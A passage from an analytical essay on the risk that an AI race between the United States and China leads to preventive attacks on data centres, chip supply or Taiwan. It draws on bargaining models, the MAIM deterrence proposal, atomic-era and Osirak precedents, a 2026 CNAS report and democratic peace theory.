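The right side of the inequality is then 0.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.2 units. A 30% chance of stopping the rival is too low, because 0.3 × 3.6 is 1.08. A 50% chance is enough, because 0.5 × 3.6 is 1.8. These figures assume that the shift in power is otherwise certain. If it isn't, an attack with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the government thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely.

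If the attack only delays the shift by two periods, a 50% chance of success is no longer enough. The delay saves 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.7 units, which is less than the autocracy would lose by attacking. The attack would therefore not be worthwhile even if it were certain to cause the delay. A certain delay would have to last at least four periods to justify attacking, and a delay with a 50% chance of success would have to last at least 11.

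Bombing would probably delay American AI rather than stop it. But a short delay could matter a lot if the two sides are close. A six-month delay would remove most of an eight-month lead, and China might use the time to draw level. In the example, an attack with a 50% chance of gaining two periods would be worthwhile if the chance of catching up permanently during that time was above about 59%. China's own AI programme would also have to survive, which is doubtful if the United States retaliated.

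The leading state can lower s by protecting its industry. According to Clark, the revised RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. A separate RAND proposal, called AGI Rideout, would also make the industry more resilient, to deter conflict without restricting the pace of progress. Such measures cost money and may slow the companies down. They could also give China a reason to attack before the new data centres were finished, for example if it thought an attack had a 50% chance of success today but would have only a 30% chance afterwards.

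### What escalation would cost

The attack in the example, with a 50% chance of permanently stopping the rival, is worthwhile only if the risk of a major war is below 8%. If that war would mean a loss of 100 units instead of 20, the limit falls to 1.6%. Nobody can estimate such risks accurately enough to be sure they are below either limit, which may be a cautious government's best reason not to attack.

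Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI model threatens nobody directly, and most of the people who would have to approve an attack have never seen a computer program change the balance of power. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to have Soviet missiles removed. The comparison is imperfect because missiles are visibly weapons and the crisis ended with a deal before either side attacked the other's homeland. Still, it shows that a nuclear power may take large risks over a change in the balance of power before any attack has happened.

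An attacker might hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons to destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead. It could reason that the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for missiles. Most of the Chinese missiles that can reach data centres on the American mainland carry nuclear warheads, and Washington might assume that any incoming missiles were nuclear. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States and the targets were in other countries. Those attacks are therefore weak evidence of how Washington would react to a surprise attack on Virginia or Texas.

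If China damaged American data centres, the United States could damage China's in return. Mueller doubts that this threat would be enough to deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. He takes this point from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). To deter Beijing, Washington would have to threaten it with something worse than losing its AI industry, but Beijing might not believe that Washington would go so far over a limited attack.

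The threat is weaker still if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. No state could bomb American data centres without being identified, but a cyberattack or a fire at a power station might leave doubt about who was responsible. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Suppose covert sabotage loses the attacker 0.05 units and carries a 0.5% risk of the same war, so that the right side of the calculation is only 0.15. Sabotage would then be worth trying with a 22% chance of a two-period delay, which is too low a chance to justify any missile strike. If China attacks American AI, it is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage than with missiles.

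Leaders who think war is coming anyway will worry less about starting one. If the Chinese government saw a 4% chance of the same war even if it did nothing, an attack that raised the risk to 5% would add only one percentage point. The right side of the original inequality would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and an 11% chance of permanently stopping the rival would be enough. This fatalism made war look acceptable to German leaders in 1914. In the revised RAND study's similar worst case, leaders think they will be at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction" and that they can use force without causing the general war they fear.

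### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace, whereas the attack discussed so far is one that China would carry out after deterrence had failed. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper argues that this is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

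Delaney breaks the proposal into three required steps: China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The safest result would be for both countries to develop AI slowly together, with each able to stop the other from racing ahead.

MAIM is close to the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a visible build-up never happens because the rival would attack it. The model suggests that MAIM might fail if the threat isn't believable, if the rival doesn't see the build-up in time, or if the side that stops can't trust that the other has stopped too.

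A common objection to MAIM is that it has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is a single, recognisable event, but an AI project becomes more dangerous by degrees. The United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. It is also hard to say when AI begins to improve itself, because companies already use AI to help build its successors. Defenders reply that vague threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursions would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so. China could also signal its limits by starting with minor cyberattacks and escalating gradually.

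The difficulty of observing American progress may be the more serious problem. A sudden improvement in algorithms could surprise China, while a false report could lead it to sabotage a project that was not close to superintelligence. Spies could reduce both risks, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want American laboratories to adopt the strongest possible cybersecurity. Any American government would find that advice very hard to accept, since weaker security would also help China steal the models.

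Dispersed computing could also undermine the threat of attack. If companies can train a model across many sites, or in hardened underground data centres, rivals may be unable to stop the training with cyberattacks or conventional bombs. Delaney answers that moving the industry underground would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models. Even if the claim were false, the armed forces might hesitate to rely on those models.

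*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. This avoids the risk of having to carry out a deterrent threat, but it requires rivals to trust each other more than they do now. MAIM also requires some trust. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Washington would probably escalate rather than slow down, so China would have to accept similar limits and let others verify them.

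### Copying and espionage

A lagging state has options besides bombing its rival or submitting to it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they had done, and then use the technology more effectively. This "fast follower" strategy would make espionage a priority and an attack counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

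Training on the outputs of American models has worked fairly well so far. A stolen model would help even more, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, contain most of what its developer used so much computing power to produce. But Delaney warns that China might not have enough chips to compete even if it had the same models. A chip shortage would matter more if countries gain power by running millions of copies of an AI than if they gain it by having a slightly better one.

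Espionage also weakens the case for an attack. If spying and copying had a 60% chance of preventing the shift in power, an attack could make a difference only in the other 40% of cases. The value of success would fall from 3.6 to about 1.4 units, and the attack would need an 83% chance of permanent success to be worthwhile, instead of 33%.

Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States. Rivals will keep pace if it cannot keep its secrets, and the race will have gained it little, but they may decide they have to use force if it can. They add that extreme security measures would probably concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack. American officials therefore cannot assume that better security makes the country safer in every respect, although the risk of theft by criminals or terrorists is a good reason to want it anyway.

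*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that a country can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how close it is, or think they are likely enough to win. This list seems too short. Rivals might understand everything and still decide that an attack would probably fail or do them too much harm. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing when they say that arguments for racing usually assume both that winning would bring a decisive advantage and that the rival understands this. People who make those assumptions should also expect the rival to consider drastic action.

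### Pressure on Taiwan's chip industry

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips in American data centres, for Nvidia and other designers. American export controls already prevent Chinese firms from buying most such chips, so a halt in production would reduce the American supply more than the Chinese one. China could try to disrupt the supply by invading the island, blockading it, or inspecting and delaying its shipping.

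A halt would slow the growth of the American lead but would not reverse it. If American companies had planned to double their computing power in a year, a year without new chips would leave them with what they had at the start, half of what they had planned. TSMC has begun making advanced AI chips in Arizona. As production outside Taiwan grows, this form of pressure will lose some of its value, which gives China a modest reason to use it sooner.

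A blockade or invasion would carry a much higher risk of war with the United States than covert sabotage would. It would also disrupt China's trade and could ruin the factories. AI alone is therefore unlikely to lead China to attack Taiwan. But Beijing has wanted to control the island for decades for other reasons, and a growing American lead in AI could help persuade it that waiting is a mistake. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into a war.

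A war over Taiwan could also remove some of the restraint that now protects data centres. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to pressure its government, even if AI had not caused the war. Delaney thinks that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. So even if China's threshold for a preventive attack on American AI is very high in peacetime, it could be much lower a week into a war that had started over something else.

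### Agreeing to slow down

China could also try to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman model the decision to race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

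That threshold is very low because the example makes winning the race worth so little. Katzke and Futerman justify this by the dangers of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a few people using it to seize power at home. A government that thought it could control superintelligence might value winning at 12, and would then race even if it trusted its rival completely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also uses game theory and finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. An agreement is attractive to the lagging state because it could stop the decline without a war. But the lagging state would have to believe that the leader would keep its word, and that any cheating could be detected in time.

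### How likely an attack is

The revised RAND study keeps Burdette and Demelash's original judgement that war is unlikely. The working paper discussed preventive wars, while the revision refers more broadly to preventive attacks and military action. Neither version's summary gives a probability. The low estimate makes sense because several unlikely conditions have to hold together. Leaders have to expect a large, fast and lasting shift in power, believe that force would stop it, think they can avoid a ruinous war, and see no better response.

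Delaney's estimate looks much higher. In addition to his 70% chance that China fears disempowerment, he thinks China would then be about 60% likely to take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. He also gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying all three gives about 25%, his estimate for MAIM as a whole. But the first two figures alone imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks will cause such a delay.

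The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which may never lead to a war. His figures are also personal judgements, and a reader could reasonably halve any of them. As he partly acknowledges, they are not independent of each other, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

Mueller gives a more general reason to expect restraint. Leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and deterrence usually succeeds even between states that hate each other. Major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are so obvious. Small attacks are harder to prevent, and a small war can grow into a large one. Damaging a substation to slow a training run might look minor and safe to the officials who approved it, but the consequences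 would depend on whether the United States found out who was responsible and on the two countries' other disputes at the time.

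## Whether the leading democracy would use force to keep its lead

The United States also has a reason to strike early. China could erase an American lead in AI through a breakthrough, a stolen model or better chips of its own. American leaders who saw that coming would be in the same position as leaders of a declining state, even though their country was still ahead. Burdette and Demelash considered a war to keep a lead the more likely kind of preventive war over AGI.

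The bargaining example suggests that being ahead does not remove the motive for preventive war. With the costs used earlier, a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 prefers war if the war would cost it less than 2.2 units. If its chance is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the limit rises to 2.6, although the drop is the same size. The limit is higher because the stronger state would probably win the stake in a war anyway, so its rival has less to offer it now for keeping the peace. The difference between the two limits is tiny compared with the cost of a nuclear war.

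Lock-in means action by the leading state to make its lead permanent. The state can attack its rival's AI programme with bombs, saboteurs or cyberattacks. It can also deny the programme what it needs, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them. American export controls are a form of denial, but the United States is not known to have attacked China's AI programme.

### Denying China the chips

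Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it adopted the company's proposals to close gaps in export controls and stop distillation, but that the opportunity might not last long. This is better-now-than-later reasoning applied to trade policy. An intelligence explosion could make a temporary lead like this permanent.

Others would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. In *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that limits on chips affect what China can buy today, while limits on the equipment would hold back its production for years. The US government has partly moved the other way and now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

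Whether denial makes war more likely depends on when it weakens the rival. Suppose that without export controls, China's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.5 now to 0.4 later. At the usual costs, peace is possible because 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.29. If the controls lower the later chance to 0.1 but leave the present one at 0.5, the result rises to 0.41, above the threshold, and China attacks. If they also cut the present chance to 0.35, the result is 0.26, which is below the threshold, and peace is possible again.

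Chip controls look closer to the dangerous kind, because they leave China's present ability to fight largely intact while its prospects in AI get worse with each generation of chips it can't buy. With controls on chipmaking equipment, even more of the effect comes later. But neither sets a deadline like the one the 1941 oil embargo set for Japan.

Beijing's fear will also depend on what it thinks the chip controls are for. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. The resulting strategy was to do everything possible to stop China from getting there first. A Chinese official who knew this history would have reason to doubt that the controls were meant only to keep chips out of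 weapons.

Supporters of the controls argue that a China with fewer chips is less able to race, so the United States can slow down for safety with less fear of being overtaken. The controls therefore weaken the American motive for an attack, even as they strengthen the Chinese one. Washington can also relax export controls in exchange for something it wants, whereas it cannot reverse the bombing of a data centre. So far, Beijing has responded by subsidising its own chip industry and restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. This is evidence that a state can respond to export restrictions with restrictions of its own, although nobody has yet tested how Beijing would respond if it believed AGI was a year away.

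### The atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for a temporary American lead in a decisive technology is the atomic bomb. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and American leaders knew the monopoly would end. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons. If such a country started making them, he wrote, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

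The United States had few atomic bombs with which to carry out such a policy, about nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to destroy its ability to advance quickly into Western Europe.

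The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In April 1950, officials led by Paul Nitze considered and rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They thought an atomic attack alone would probably not make Moscow give in and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

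Some American officials argued publicly for preventive war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later a newspaper quoted Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, as saying he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech and the Air Force suspended Anderson. President Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

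Eisenhower took the idea more seriously in private. In the 1953 memo where he worried about the cost of staying ahead, he wrote that the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this violated every principle on which the nation was founded.

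By 1954 a war might have gone much better for the United States than in 1949. It had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, against roughly 150 for the Soviet Union, which had few aircraft that could reach American cities. But Eisenhower could not see what victory would be worth. In June he asked a group of officers what the civilised world would do with a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and a starving population. In August he told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war, and around the end of the year his administration made rejecting it part of its basic policy.

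### The plans against China's bomb

A decade later, American officials considered stopping China from getting the bomb. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a list of options that ran from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air strikes and an attack with a tactical nuclear weapon. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to seek Soviet cooperation. That July his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev was not interested.

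Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against an attack. In 1964 he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would want the bombs mainly to deter an attack. American aircraft might miss undiscovered facilities, and China could rebuild the ones they hit. He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability was not important enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

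In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. But if the United States went to war with China for some other reason, they thought it should seriously consider attacking China's nuclear facilities. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

In August, American analysts estimated that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, and they expected it to use plutonium. China tested sooner and used enriched uranium. An air strike planned around plutonium production could therefore have left the programme on schedule. A president who attacked a rival's AI project would have to rely on evidence at least as uncertain. The outcome of the Chinese test was also less terrible than Kennedy had feared, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

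### Whether a norm restrained the presidents

The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that moral belief decisively affected these decisions. He says that for several decades after 1945, American politicians and citizens considered a war begun without an attack or a truly imminent threat to be aggression, and contrary to the country's character. He calls this the anti-preventive war norm.

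It is hard to show that the norm was decisive in the 1940s, because the Harmon committee's findings would have given even a president with no scruples enough reason to stay at peace. Silverstone's case is stronger for 1954, when the United States had a large nuclear advantage and Ridgway objected in a secret document, with no public to impress. Even then, Eisenhower's question about what to do with a ruined continent was mostly about whether the war was worth winning. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has also shown that worry about the shifting nuclear balance reached much further into the government than Truman's speech suggests.

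In 1964 the norm seems to have had less effect on officials' goals than on when they were willing to attack. Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike, but they were ready to consider the same strike if a war with China began for another reason.

The norm may also have worked by making an attack more politically damaging to the attacker. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study led by Karl Mueller for the US Air Force, treats the decision as depending on how certain the threat is and how much the attacker gains by acting first. Political harm at home and abroad can cancel a large military gain. In October 1973, for example, Israel's government decided not to preempt an Egyptian attack because of the political consequences. If voters and allies punish aggression, even a leader who cares only about power will hold back, and a historian will find it hard to tell whether the restraint came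 from conscience or self-interest.

Silverstone thinks the American norm against preventive war had faded by the 1990s. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, and the Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003, with little sign of the old objection. If he is right, Truman and Eisenhower's restraint is weak evidence about how a president would treat a Chinese AGI project now.

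### The weapons programmes that democracies attacked

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A country attacking an AI project would also have a reason to act early. An attack during a training run might stop a model from being finished, but once the run is over, its developers can copy the weights elsewhere.

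Israel's 1981 air raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but did not stop the nuclear programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option before the raid, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined effort. Iraq was getting close to a bomb when the 1991 war interrupted its work.

In 2007 Israel asked the United States to destroy a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined. Israel bombed the site that September, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not admit the strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, pretend that nothing important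 had happened.

Iran is the most recent case, and its outcome is the least clear. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian enrichment sites, and cruise missiles hit a third nuclear site. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in response, and a ceasefire followed within two days. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years. But Iran then restricted international inspections, so outsiders could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.

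In February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States began a new campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Iran's retaliation was broader this time and included the drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The Conversation describes these as the first deliberate wartime attacks by a country on commercial data centres. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive, reaching banks and consumer services. In September CNAS reported that the campaign had also taken a tremendous toll on the American munitions stockpile, using up over half of the high-end missile interceptors.

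These democracies did not attack every programme they feared, and the target's ability to hit back explains much of the difference.

| Target | What it could do in return | What the democracy did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Invade Western Europe, and use atomic bombs after 1949 | The United States did not attack |
| China, 1963–64 | Fight a large land war in Asia | The United States did not attack |
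| Iraq, 1981 | Very little, since it was already at war with Iran | Israel bombed the reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | Shell Seoul with artillery | The United States planned a strike but negotiated |
| Syria, 2007 | Fire missiles at Israeli cities, some with chemical warheads | Israel bombed the reactor and kept quiet |
| Iran, 2025 | Fire missiles at Israel and at American bases | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

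The pattern isn't perfect. Syria could have done Israel serious harm, and the secrecy may have mattered as much as the balance of forces. Still, none of the countries that democracies bombed had nuclear weapons. China was strong enough to make Washington hesitate in 1964, when it had none, and it now has a nuclear arsenal. An American strike on its data centres would be unlike any of the attacks in the table, and on this evidence a president would be very unlikely to order one in peacetime.

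Covert sabotage is easier to imagine than bombing. Around 2010, the American and Israeli computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without starting a war. Although China's AI laboratories would be harder to damage in secret for long, the precedent would appeal to officials who wanted to act but were afraid to bomb the laboratories.

### The proposal for an exercise

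The most prominent recent proposal is CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published on 27 August 2026. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. Both countries are trying to build AGI in the first phase, one gets close in the second, that country alone has it in the third, and both have it in the fourth.

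The motive for a preventive attack should be strongest when one state is about to reach AGI, because its rival can still hope to stop it. But Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival or tie it to a single moment. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps likewise argues that the danger comes largely from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are most likely to miscalculate.

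One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that the government run an exercise to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. The summary of the report does not mention bombing. Stokes also recommends talks with China about AGI, better ways of tracking progress towards it, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

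The body of the report does discuss force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages in which Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He writes that conventional bombs can destroy data centres, but that using them would cross a major threshold in relations with China. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (2026), he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

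Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy.

Stokes, the former official, asked the government to study an attack in case China was about to reach AGI first. He did not recommend attacking a China that was still months behind. Press headlines made his request sound like a demand for war, and Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents its title as his advice. Predd and colleagues had already run exercises of this general kind.

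The criticism of the idea itself is stronger. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later. In RAND's terms, the threat would be too uncertain to justify the attack. Stokes himself writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. If so, and if the United States could also copy or steal a Chinese AGI, it would have little reason to risk a nuclear war to prevent one.

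An exercise could show officials how badly a strike would go, but it could also make the option familiar. Others besides Stokes have raised it. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, says that talk of bombing data centres is irresponsible but is taking hold in capitals around the world. He expects the temptation to grow as governments come to believe that AGI could bring a permanent advantage.

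### How people in China reacted

Chinese commentators responded within days. In Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao says Americans are treating AGI like a nuclear weapon to be contained, when it is more like the internet, a foundation for almost every other technology. The comparison helps explain why an attack would cause such anger. Much of what runs in a data centre is ordinary business, so a government that bombed one would have a weaker claim to be removing a weapon than if it had bombed a weapons plant.

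*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese outlet Guancha republished by China.com, concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy but complains that openly discussing strikes on Chinese data centers still poisons the atmosphere. The timing was awkward because the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, as Taiwan's 愛傳媒 noted in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026).

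Hu Xijin (2026), a retired former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times writing as a private citizen, gave the harshest reply in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*. He warned readers not to dismiss Stokes as a lone extremist, since American experts move between think tanks and government. He argued that as the United States loses its technological advantage, people like Stokes will rely on the country's last trump card, military power. He thought Washington might attack if it believed it could destroy the data centres and expected China not to hit back.

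Hu therefore wants China to make its retaliation certain. He wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and attack American bases and data centres in Asia, as well as targets in the United States. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He says he does not want a war and that firmness is the way to prevent one.

Hu's column shows how a proposal for an American exercise can be used to argue for more Chinese warheads. It does not show what the Chinese government would do, and Hu himself notes that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. His proposal to put a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile and fire it at the American mainland would be especially dangerous, because the president would have less than an hour to decide whether it was nuclear.

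## What democratic peace theory says about a democracy and an autocracy

The United States and China are a mixed pair, one a democracy and the other not. The democratic peace applies only between democracies, so it gives no reason to expect peace between Washington and Beijing, whichever leads in AI. But several researchers have tried to extend the theory to mixed pairs or to preventive war, and their work is more directly relevant to the risk.

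### What the finding covers

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant suggested that the spread of republican government could end the constant wars between European states. His idea remained political philosophy until researchers began to test it against the record of wars in the mid-twentieth century (Stanford CDDRL, 2026). The record supports him well for pairs of democracies. Levy (1988), in *Domestic Politics and War*, thought the absence of war between democracies was as close as the field had come to "an empirical law".

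Much of the same research also finds that democracies fight about as many wars as other states do, and that they start some of them. If that is right and democracies rarely fight each other, mixed pairs must fight fairly often. Suppose a world has five democracies and 15 autocracies, each state fights exactly one war in a century, and no democracy fights another. The five democracies must then fight five of the autocracies, so there are five wars among 75 mixed pairs, or one for every 15 pairs. The other ten autocracies fight each other, so there are five wars among 105 all-autocracy pairs, or one for every 21. Mixed pairs are therefore the most likely to fight in this example. The real record is less regular, and some researchers think democracies are somewhat more peaceful in general, but even if they are, a mixed pair gets no special protection.

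Researchers also disagree about why democracies don't fight each other. In *The War-Proneness of Democratic Regimes* (1976), Melvin Small and J. David Singer suggested geography as an explanation instead of shared values, because few democracies had bordered each other since 1816.

Most of these studies count a conflict between states as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. Israel's air raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 falls far below that threshold, and so would the sabotage of a data centre. Two states could therefore carry out most of the attacks that people worry about in an AI race and still be recorded as never having fought a war with each other.

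### Whether declining democracies start preventive wars

The political scientist Randall Schweller applied the theory more directly to shifting power in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), which examined what a declining dominant state does as a challenger catches up. On a strict reading of power politics, it should attack while it can. He found that declining authoritarian leaders had usually preferred to do so, but that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Declining democracies had come to terms with the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on whether the challenger was also a democracy.

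His explanation is that democratic voters and institutions make such a war very hard to start. Britain in the 1930s is an example. Winston Churchill accused Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin of failing to propose a larger rearmament effort in 1935. Baldwin replied that "this pacific democracy" would not have rallied to the cause, and that nothing would have made his election defeat more certain. Anthony Eden, who was foreign secretary when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, wrote in his memoirs that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to use force.

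But historians disagree about whether Britain and France could have won in 1936. Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was by then far stronger than both of them together, while Williamson Murray thinks they could have beaten it as late as 1938. If Schuker is right, Britain and France had a good reason not to attack that had nothing to do with democracy. Great powers also lose their lead so rarely that the absence of preventive wars by declining democracies doesn't prove much. If there had been only ten cases of a democracy in decline, finding no preventive wars would still be consistent with a true rate of about one war in every four cases.

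Schweller's argument is mildly reassuring about the United States. If China were about to overtake it in AI, he would expect Washington to spend more and look for allies, roughly as Amodei's entente strategy recommends, rather than start a preventive war. If the American lead is growing, however, China is the declining state, and Schweller expects no such restraint from an autocracy.

This implies only that China's political system gives no extra reason to expect peace, not that China would attack. Schweller studied dominant powers in decline, and China does not dominate AI now. He also notes that declining autocracies sometimes hold back, as France did in 1866 when it let Prussia and Austria fight for the leadership of Germany. Shortly before his article appeared, the Soviet Union declined without starting a preventive war.

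Schweller also limits his claim about democracies, saying in a footnote that public opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents but not on weak ones. A growing American lead in AI would make China a weaker opponent, so this restraint would fade as the United States became more able to impose its will. China would still count as a strong opponent as long as it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but much of the restraint would then come from those weapons.

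### The democracies that did attack

*Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (Levy 2008) examines Schweller's argument, and Levy wrote in a later article that the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars is too strong. Most of his counterexamples involve Israel and the United States. Israel struck reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States fought Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when its leaders justified war largely by the fear that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons.

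Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, which Levy and Gochal study in *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001), is the oldest of these cases and in some ways the clearest. In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy many modern weapons from Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of war with Egypt was inevitable, and at first they failed to get comparable arms from France or the United States. Israel invaded the Sinai in October 1956, in coordination with Britain and France.

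Researchers disagree about whether the 1956 war counts as preventive. Silverstone, whose later book credits a moral norm with restraining American presidents in the early Cold War, described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the first preventive war fought by a democracy. The disagreement is over how large a part the preventive motive must play. Levy says he can think of no war in which that motive was sufficient, and thinks the 1956 war had other necessary causes.

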